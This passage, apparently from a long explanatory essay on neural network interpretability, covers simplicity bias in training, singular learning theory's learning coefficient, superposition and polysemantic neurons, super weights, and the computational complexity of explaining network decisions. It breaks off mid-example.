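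In a much larger test, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even from odd handwritten digits, stopping when it classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They repeated this a million times from different starting weights and recorded each network's answers on 100 further images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions if networks that give the same 100 answers count as the same function.

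For the comparison, Mingard and colleagues needed the probability of each function among random networks that fit the training images. A randomly drawn network would almost never fit all 10,000 images, so they took a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both the SGD and Gaussian process samples. The 913 functions that appeared in both accounted for 97.70% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. The average error on the 100 images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

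This is strong evidence that volume largely determines which functions SGD finds, at least on small classification tasks. The evidence covers only common functions, because rare ones never appeared in the samples. Details of training also matter. An idealised gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, did not find functions that made up about a third of SGD's probability. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the step size is responsible.

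### Architectures without the bias

*A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) objected that the bias towards simple functions depends strongly on the activation function, the depth, and the spread of the random weights. It repeated the Boolean experiment with 10,000 draws for each of many combinations of these settings. With ReLU, a single function could make up more than 10% of the draws. In one setting with an S-shaped activation function, the bias disappeared, except that reversing all the inputs had to reverse the output.

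Later work confirmed that ReLU is a special case. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found that random ReLU networks computed simple functions regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With some other activation functions, larger weights and more layers made the functions much more complex. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proved that adding ReLU layers strengthens a bias towards functions that give the same output for most inputs. But among functions that output 1 for the same number of inputs, the preference for simple ones depended on how the weights were drawn.

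This dependence lets researchers vary the bias, which makes it easier to test whether the bias, rather than some other property of networks, produces good performance. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) used tanh networks, in which drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias. Networks with a weaker bias made significantly more errors on new inputs when the target function was simple, but all the networks did badly when it was very complex.

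The scale of the initial weights does not always matter. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data that could be classified using either one simple linear feature or several more complicated ones. The networks relied only on the linear feature, even when their initial weights were ten times larger or smaller than usual. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies simplicity bias as a cause of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue that happens to match the training labels, and of difficulty in representing sharp edges in images.

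"Simple" must also mean something narrower than "having a short description". *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proved that random deep networks tend to compute functions whose output stays the same under large changes to the input, but it notes that not every simple function is likely. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, has a one-line definition, but changing any single input changes its output.

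### The learning coefficient

P(f) covers every setting of the weights that produces f, wherever it lies in weight space. Someone studying a trained network has only one setting, and may want to know how much the weights can change around it without changing the network's behaviour. Researchers often measure the curvature of the loss there, and call a solution flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it. But Zhang and colleagues point out that rescaling ReLU neurons can change the curvature arbitrarily without affecting P(f).

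Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures instead how fast a volume shrinks. Take all settings near the trained weights w* whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As the tolerance ε approaches zero, their volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Stretching the weights changes c but not λ. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that are half again closer to the best loss.

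If the data determine all d weights, λ is d/2. Suppose the function f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ should always output zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, the mean squared error is w₁² + w₂². The weights with a loss below ε then form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ is 1.

Now fit f(x) = w₁w₂x to zero. The loss is w₁²w₂², and it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a single point. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε where |w₁w₂| < √ε. Each quarter of the square contributes an area of √ε + √ε · ln(1/√ε), so

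V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

The exponent of ε is now ½, so λ = ½, and the logarithmic factor gives m = 2. The table shows how much of the square is available for each network.

| Tolerated loss ε | Both weights pinned down, λ = 1 | f(x) = w₁w₂x, λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |

At w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the arms of the cross meet, the loss w₁²w₂² has no curvature in any direction. But λ is still 1/2 there, because the loss rises when both weights move away from zero. Counting curved directions would miss this and suggest that the data leave both weights free. Away from the centre, for example at w₁ = ½ and w₂ = 0, the data constrain only w₂, and λ is again 1/2, but without the logarithm.

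In simpler cases, λ is half the number of independent directions that affect the function on the data. The four-weight network that computes |x| has two such directions, so its λ is 1 instead of 2. Reversing the sign of one output weight gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. This network also has λ = 1, although its output differs for every negative input. The learning coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain the weights, so two networks that compute different functions can have the same coefficient.

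λ also affects which solution is more probable in Bayesian statistics, where one starts with a distribution over weights and updates it on n examples. If two solutions fit the examples equally well, the log odds in favour of the one with the lower λ are roughly the difference in λ times log n. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, the odds are about 10,000 to 1, ignoring smaller terms.

Nobody can compute these volumes exactly for a language model. Researchers usually estimate λ with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient descent. For this purpose, they also add a term that pulls the weights back towards their trained values. The method samples nearby weights with low loss, and λ is estimated as the average rise in loss over the trained weights, multiplied by a known factor.

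### Finding structure by disturbing the weights

The same wandering can show which parts of a network and which inputs belong together. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compare inputs z and z′ by the covariance of their losses:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

where w varies over settings near the trained weights. Take the two-neuron network with w₁ near 1 and w₂ near −1. Its error at x = 3 and x = 5 depends only on w₁, so those errors rise and fall together. At x = −3 the error depends only on w₂, so its covariance with the other two is zero.

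Adam and colleagues first tried the kernel on a two-layer transformer trained to add and divide modulo 97. Over 10,000 inputs, it separated addition from division, with covariances between the tasks close to zero. They then applied it to 10,000 photographs and Inception-v1, an image classifier. The kernel grouped the photographs much as WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary, groups their labels. Animals were separate from objects, and dogs formed a cluster among the animals. The calculation took three hours on four A100 processors. The kernel only shows correlations, as Adam and colleagues stress, so a researcher would still have to find the mechanism that two related inputs share.

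Susceptibilities relate inputs to parts of the network. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, studied a language model with three million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. For each head, they hold the other weights fixed and consider the average rise in loss as the head's own weights vary. The head's susceptibility to a word in context is the rate at which this average changes when the training data shift slightly towards that word. It can be calculated without retraining:

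χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in overall loss from varying the head, ℓ is the loss on that word, and L is the average loss. After subtracting each head's mean, a negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the word, and a positive value that it suppresses it.

Baker and colleagues took 20,000 text fragments (tokens) from each of several datasets and looked for combinations of heads whose susceptibilities varied together. The strongest combination explained 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and mainly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second strongest explained only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it separated five heads from the other eleven. Earlier work had identified those five as the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, for example by predicting "cat" after "the cat … the". The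 same separation appeared in all four independently trained models.

This result is notable because the method was given no information about which heads to find. But the combination that distinguished them accounted for little of the variance, and researchers recognised it because they already knew the circuit. Baker and colleagues also say that the effect of SGLD's settings on the estimates is poorly understood.

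### Choosing training data to shape a network

Wang and Murfet run this method in reverse. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the training data changes the chosen internal measurements by dμ = χ dh. Someone who wants a particular dμ can therefore solve for the smallest suitable change in the data:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for division by a matrix. They call this patterning.

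They first changed how much the tokens associated with the induction circuit counted during training, to 0, 1, 2 or 4 times the usual amount, and trained four models at each level. When the tokens counted for nothing, the circuit almost never formed. When they counted four times as much, it formed earlier, and models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The direction of the effect is unsurprising, since a model that is never rewarded for continuing repetitions is unlikely to learn how.

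Their other experiment is a harder test. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of parentheses was properly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting. Its accuracy on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a model that checks the nesting rejects them and scores near 1, while a model that counts accepts them and scores near 0.

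Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to look for examples that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. One kind was a nested string with two extra closing parentheses, such as "(())))". It is invalid under both rules, so it doesn't directly show which rule is right. Adding such strings raised λ for nesting models and left it almost unchanged for counting models. All 100 models retrained with these strings learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell from 0.310 to 0.004.

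The opposite intervention was less convincing. Strings chosen to raise λ for counting models instead lowered it for both kinds of model, and more for nesting models. Average accuracy over 100 new models rose to 0.497 as intended, but not because λ had risen for counting models. Wang and Murfet suggest that the theory, which concerns infinitesimal changes in the data, may not hold for changes of this size. The method also assumes that SGD favours the same solutions as Bayesian inference. They call this a hypothesis, despite the evidence from Mingard and colleagues.

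### A test on a billion-weight model

If λ shows which components matter, it should agree with ablation, in which researchers remove a component and measure how much the output changes. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) compares the two in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights and 154 saved stages of training. The paper examines the model's 128 attention heads and 16 blocks of ordinary neurons while the model predicts closing brackets.

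Ji and colleagues found that, at the usual settings for the standard estimates, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained model. When the pull back towards the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the pull alone determined the estimate. They therefore accepted only changes to the weights that kept the predictions almost the same.

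At the end of training, the ranking of the 144 components by λ agreed fairly well with their ranking by ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. During training, changes in a component's average curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect, but this was still 0.50 when the component's ablation effect was replaced with the median for the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore came from trends that all the components shared.

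A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to λ, did worse on the components that mattered most for the task. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.09 with changes in these components' ablation effects, compared with 0.47 for the other components. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more influential by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained. Adding up separate measurements also failed for the eight heads in the first layer, which can partly replace one another. The sum of their curvatures correlated with the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

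Ji and colleagues had to intervene on the components' activations to find out what the components compute. They identified directions that encode which brackets are still open and removed them from the output of the components that write this information. The model's accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60%.

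## Why does a single weight rarely have one meaning?

A weight sets how strongly one activation affects another, so nobody can tell what it does without knowing what those two activations stand for. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares weights to the instructions of a compiled program and activations to its variables. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y are.

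A single weight rarely has one meaning, for three reasons. Its effect on the output depends on the input and the other weights. Networks spread concepts over many neurons. They can also represent more features than they have neurons, where a feature is a property of the input, such as a dog's ear in a photograph.

### The same weight at different inputs

Take one neuron of a two-layer network, with two inputs and an output weight a:

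f(x₁, x₂) = a·ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

The whole network would add many such terms, but only this one contains w₁. The derivative of the output with respect to w₁ is therefore

∂f/∂w₁ = a·x₁ if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0, and 0 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ < 0

Let a = 2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. At the input (3, 1), the neuron receives 3 − 1 = 2, so it is on and the derivative is 2 × 3 = 6. Raising w₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.6. At the input (3, 5), the neuron receives 3 − 5 = −2, so it is off, the derivative is 0, and the same increase in w₁ doesn't change the output. x₁ is 3 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from x₂, which w₁ never multiplies.

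The effect of w₁ also depends on the other weights, as in the earlier network for |x|. If w₂ were −0.5, the neuron would be on at (3, 5) and the derivative there would be 6. If a were −2, raising w₁ would lower the output instead of raising it. A derivative describes only very small changes, so a derivative of zero doesn't show that the weight is irrelevant at that input. For example, raising w₁ from 1 to 2 switches the neuron on at (3, 5) and increases the output from 0 to 2.

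In a deeper network, the derivative of the output with respect to any weight is a product h·δ, where h is the activation that the weight multiplies and δ is the rate at which the output changes with the receiving neuron's total input. Earlier weights affect h, the layers between the receiving neuron and the output affect δ, and both h and δ vary with the network's input.

A weight can depend on context in this way and still be readable. A line in an ordinary program may also have no effect on some runs, and programmers can still say what it does. If researchers knew that one neuron detects wheels and another detects cars, they could interpret a positive weight from the first to the second as treating wheels as evidence for a car, even at inputs where the car neuron stays off. Olah similarly argues that if neurons had clear meanings, "each parameter can be thought of independently as connecting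 two features". Whether a weight is readable therefore depends largely on whether the neurons it connects have clear meanings.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The simplest code would give every concept its own neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces distributed representations to two works from 1986. In one, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed how a network could distribute concepts over multiple neurons. In the other, Hinton showed that networks can learn such representations, with neurons that encode interpretable features of the concepts.

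Suppose one unit encodes "royal" and another "male". Then "king" is (1, 1), "queen" is (1, 0), "man" is (0, 1) and "woman" is (0, 0). Neither unit stands for "king", and any weight that multiplies the second unit affects "king" and "man" alike. This scheme needs fewer units, since ten on-off units can distinguish 1,024 concepts, compared with ten if each concept had its own unit. The weights are still readable, because each unit encodes one feature.

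But a network can spread the features themselves over several units. Let the two activations be

u₁ = (royal + male)/√2 and u₂ = (royal − male)/√2

A later neuron that responds to "male" needs weights of 0.71 on u₁ and −0.71 on u₂. One that responds to "royal" needs 0.71 on both. The weight on u₁ is the same in each case, so that weight alone is not enough to identify which feature the neuron responds to.

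Language models show signs of this. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues of the neurons that hold a model's knowledge of particular relations, such as that between a country and its capital. The study found that knowledge of one relation was spread across many neurons, that some neurons served several relations, and that switching off the neurons for one relation could affect others.

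### More features than neurons

In the kings and queens example, two units represent two features, so a rotation can give each feature its own unit again. No rotation can do this in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to use superposition when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

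Their model compresses n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and b contains the biases. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by the importance of each feature. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and WᵀW contains the overlap, or inner product, of every pair of directions.

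Elhage and colleagues trained this model with two dimensions and five features of different importance. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and did not represent the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

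In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, the weights are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second hidden unit | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so their dot product is cos 72° = 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart, so theirs is cos 144° = −0.81. If feature 1 alone is active, with a strength of 1 and no biases, multiplying by WᵀW gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the output is (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31). A bias of −0.31 would also remove the two false signals, but it would reduce the true one to 0.69.

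The ReLU is what makes the arrangement worthwhile. Without it, and with equally important features, the squared errors over the five inputs that have a single feature switched on add up to

Σ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and the second sum covers all ordered pairs of different features. The first term is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference between them. With a ReLU and no biases, negative overlaps cost nothing at these inputs. The totals for the three arrangements are:

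| Arrangement | Error without ReLU | Error with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three left out | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs, one feature left out | 5 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 7.5 | 0.95 |

Sparsity matters because the pentagon can fail badly when several features are on together. If features 1 and 3 both have a strength of 1, the output is (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0), where the strongest signal is for feature 2, which is absent. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features occur together in only 8% of inputs, but at 50% sparsity they do in 81%. A network can therefore represent more features when they are sparse, though it will occasionally make mistakes. The gain can be large in high dimensions, because a space of m dimensions has only m directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with m.

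In the pentagon, the weights in the first row connect the first hidden unit to all five features. Rotating the pentagon changes the entries of W without changing the output, but no rotation can make more than one entry zero, because no two of the directions are at right angles. Later weights also affect several features at once. Suppose a later neuron detects feature 1 by putting a weight of 1 on the first hidden unit and 0 on the second. Raising the first weight to 1.1 strengthens the response to feature 1 by 0.1, but because the network packs five features into two hidden units, it also raises the response to features 2 and 5 by 0.03 each and lowers the response to features 3 and 4 by 0.08 each.

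Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can also compute with features in superposition, for example by taking their absolute values. They suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. But they say it is very unclear how much of the toy model carries over to real networks.

One reason for doubt is that the toy features occur independently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most research on superposition has assumed this and treated interference as something the network should minimise and filter out. Correlations would clearly matter in the pentagon, because features 1 and 2 can occur together with little harm, giving (1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0), while features 1 and 3 cannot. The amount of superposition also depends on how the network is trained. *Superposition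 Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay changed the amount substantially in toy models with 1,000 features.

### What the neurons of trained networks respond to

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception-v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be rare in large language models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL.

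Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but finding one doesn't prove superposition. The unit u₁ above responds to both "royal" and "male" although the network has as many units as features. The LessWrong forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the other two, the network represents features nonlinearly or has a compositional representation that doesn't consist of features.

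Some neurons that seem polysemantic may have a single meaning that researchers missed. Cammarata, who helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous in a 2020 paper, argued this in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on which data a researcher looks at. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's description of a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Three researchers who tested it separately on English text, addresses and Bengali could have described it in three different ways. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

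Cammarata proposes that most neurons that still look polysemantic developed through "recursive generalization". His example is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Recursive generalization groups things that are related for the network, which makes it almost the opposite of superposition, where unrelated things that rarely occur together are grouped. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He also estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

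These figures seriously challenge the view that clear neurons are rare, but they are less dramatic than they look. thezvi warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not based on directly comparable figures. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose and thinks several of his examples still look polysemantic. The definition matters because people who look long enough can often find something in common between two unrelated things. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the famous neuron does still detect both cats and cars, which share the V shape.

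A later neuron that should respond to cats but not to cars needs other inputs to tell them apart, whether the first neuron detects V shapes or an arbitrary mixture, so the choice between these descriptions matters less for the weights than it might seem. Counting poles separately also hides the fact that the same outgoing weight multiplies both the positive and the negative activations of a neuron. If the two poles have different jobs, the weight serves both. Nanda raises the further problem that a neuron's role may depend on which other neurons fire with it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could have a quite different role when it fires together with one for socks. Even a correct description of every neuron would not explain such combinations.

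### Super weights

A few weights have nearly the same effect whatever the input. According to Subramanian and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found individual weights whose removal makes a language model useless, and called them super weights. They identified these weights from a single run of each model. To test whether super weights stay the same across inputs, Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion weights, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes in every passage. The next most consistent weight did so in only 63.3%.

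They then set the known super weights to zero in five models, which severely damaged all five. One measure of the damage is perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that a model predicts text about as badly as someone guessing among ten equally likely tokens. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. OLMo-1B's rose by a factor of 3,663, and its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from about 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. OLMo-7B's accuracy on these questions fell less, from 73.3% to 60.5%, even though it could no longer predict ordinary text well.

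In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues set the weights with the largest values to zero and found no measurable effect. A large value therefore doesn't make a weight important. These models may still have super weights that a search for spikes in activation would have found.

A weight can also be important without being useful for changing a model's behaviour. Subramanian and colleagues trained the OLMo models further on science questions while allowing only the largest 100 to 8,192 weights to change. Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers of OLMo-1B, accuracy rose to 64.18%. However, their own test on other models had shown that size is an unreliable sign of a super weight, and thousands of large weights are a much broader group than the nine that always produced the largest spikes.

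Unlike most weights, a super weight matters a great deal by itself, but it is a poor example of a weight with a readable meaning. Removing one damages nearly everything the model does. This shows that the rest of the network relies on the activation spike that the weight produces, but it doesn't connect the weight to any particular feature or behaviour.

### Would different coordinates solve the problem?

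Some weights are hard to interpret only because the network is described in the wrong coordinates. This is true of the weights that use the units u₁ and u₂, which become readable after a rotation that makes one coordinate "royal" and the other "male". It is also true of the residual stream of a transformer, which we can rotate without changing the function the network computes. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has no privileged basis, or naturally favoured set of axes, so there is no reason to expect its individual numbers to have meanings.

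Neurons with an activation function are different, because the function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose we replace two neurons with their sum and their difference. The inputs (1, −1) and (0, 0) both have a sum of 0, but after the ReLU the sums are 1 and 0. The sum after the ReLU depends on more than the sum before it, so the function no longer acts on each coordinate separately. The activation function therefore encourages features to line up with neurons, although Elhage and colleagues stress that they often don't.

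If a network uses superposition, it has more features than axes, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Researchers instead need more directions than the space has dimensions, and a method that describes each activation with only a few of them. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) discusses how to recover features this way. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's activations from a large number of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Unlike a rotation, a sparse autoencoder loses some information, and the features it produces may not be the ones the network uses.

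Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how much the choice matters in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the circuit, or set of components, that makes the model continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of each block of neurons, after a weight matrix has mixed the neurons' activations together. Using the activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough, as few components as in circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

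Arora and colleagues checked such a circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it with their averages, and found that the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb. Replacing the activations inside the circuit instead removed almost all of that preference. They also found small sets of neurons that carry out single steps of a longer inference, such as getting from a city to its state, and altering these neurons could change the model's answer.

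So the difficulty was partly in the choice of coordinates, and the better coordinates were the network's own neurons. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are a good place to start, but it does not show that each neuron has one meaning. The method selects neurons for their effect on one task, and a neuron that helps to choose between "is" and "are" may do something else in other sentences. Even this simple choice takes about 200 neurons, each with thousands of incoming and outgoing weights.

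## How hard is it in principle to explain behaviour from weights?

The circuit of about 200 neurons for choosing between "is" and "are" was found by estimating each neuron's influence. Such estimates don't guarantee that a circuit works on every input, that it is as small as possible, or that no other circuit would do equally well. The first two guarantees can take an infeasible amount of computation. The third is often impossible to get, because several explanations can fit the same network.

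### Writing a logical formula into the weights

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture, still unproved, known as P ≠ NP.

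The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability: can we set the variables of a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true? Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give each bracket a ReLU neuron that switches on when the bracket is false:

u₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
u₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
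f = 1 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃

The first bracket is false only when both variables are 0, in which case u₁ is 1. The network outputs 1 exactly when all three brackets are true, which happens only at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. If we add a fourth bracket, (x₁ or not x₂), with the neuron u₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the network outputs 0 for every combination of 0s and 1s.

The same recipe turns a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 brackets into a network with 1,000 hidden neurons. Some combination of 0s and 1s makes this network output 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. If inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, the recipe needs a small addition, because the four-bracket network outputs 1 at x₁ = x₂ = ½. Subtracting x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x fixes this, because it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

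Verification, the general form of this question, means checking whether a network's outputs meet some condition for every input in a given region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) cites a 2017 theorem by Katz and colleagues that exact verification is NP-hard for networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, and linear conditions on the inputs and outputs.

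Every hidden neuron in the formula network has one clear meaning, and anyone can read the formula off the weights, but the question about the network's outputs is still hard. So this kind of difficulty doesn't come from superposition or missing labels, and ordinary software has it too.

### Explaining one decision

Suppose someone wants to know only why a network gave a particular answer to a particular input. Consider the rule "(x₁ and x₂) or not x₃", which a network can compute as

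f = 1 − ReLU(x₃ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1))

At the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. One kind of explanation is the smallest change that would reverse the answer, which here is changing either x₁ or x₂ to 0. Another is a sufficient reason, a set of inputs whose values guarantee the answer whatever the others are. The smallest one here is x₁ and x₂ together. We can also fix some inputs and count how many settings of the others give a 1. With x₃ fixed at 1, only one of the four settings of x₁ and x₂ does.

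*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how computationally hard it is to answer such questions for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. Decision diagrams, which include decision trees, check one input at a time and branch on its value. Perceptrons are linear models that output yes when a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold.

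| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many settings of the free inputs give a 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

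A coNP-complete problem is as hard as showing that a formula has no satisfying assignment, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if any NP question could be answered in a single step. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, but this is also unproved.

The results mostly agree with the common opinion that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. Barceló and colleagues also proved that some of these questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. But the table includes exceptions. Counting is as hard for a perceptron as for a deep network, although a perceptron has one weight per input and no hidden neurons, and finding a small sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision diagrams. Some questions about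 a model can therefore be hard to answer even when the model is easy to read. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability.

People often need less than a guarantee. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies sets of inputs that, when held fixed, preserve the answer with probability at least δ while the other inputs are randomised. In the example, keeping x₁ = 1 and randomising the rest gives the original answer three-quarters of the time, so x₁ alone is enough for δ = 0.75, while δ = 1 requires x₂ as well.

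This relaxation doesn't make the general problem easy. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for any fixed δ with ½ ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether some set of at most k inputs is enough is complete for NP^PP. Their proof is for Boolean circuits, which they treat as a special case of neural networks. NP^PP reflects both the number of sets to consider and the difficulty of calculating the exact probability for even one set. Sampling can estimate that probability well enough unless it is very close to δ, but it doesn't reduce the number of sets to consider.

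An efficient algorithm also cannot reliably come close to the smallest set of relevant inputs. With d inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0, unless P = NP. Returning all d inputs is already within a factor of d, so an efficient algorithm cannot guarantee a much better result than that.

### Finding a circuit

These results concern explanations in terms of inputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about a network's components. One is whether some circuit of at most a given size gives the same output as the whole network when we remove everything else. Deciding this is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs at once.

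A toy network from Hadad and colleagues shows why small circuits are hard to find. It has two binary inputs and six components, and outputs 1 when an odd number of the components are 1:

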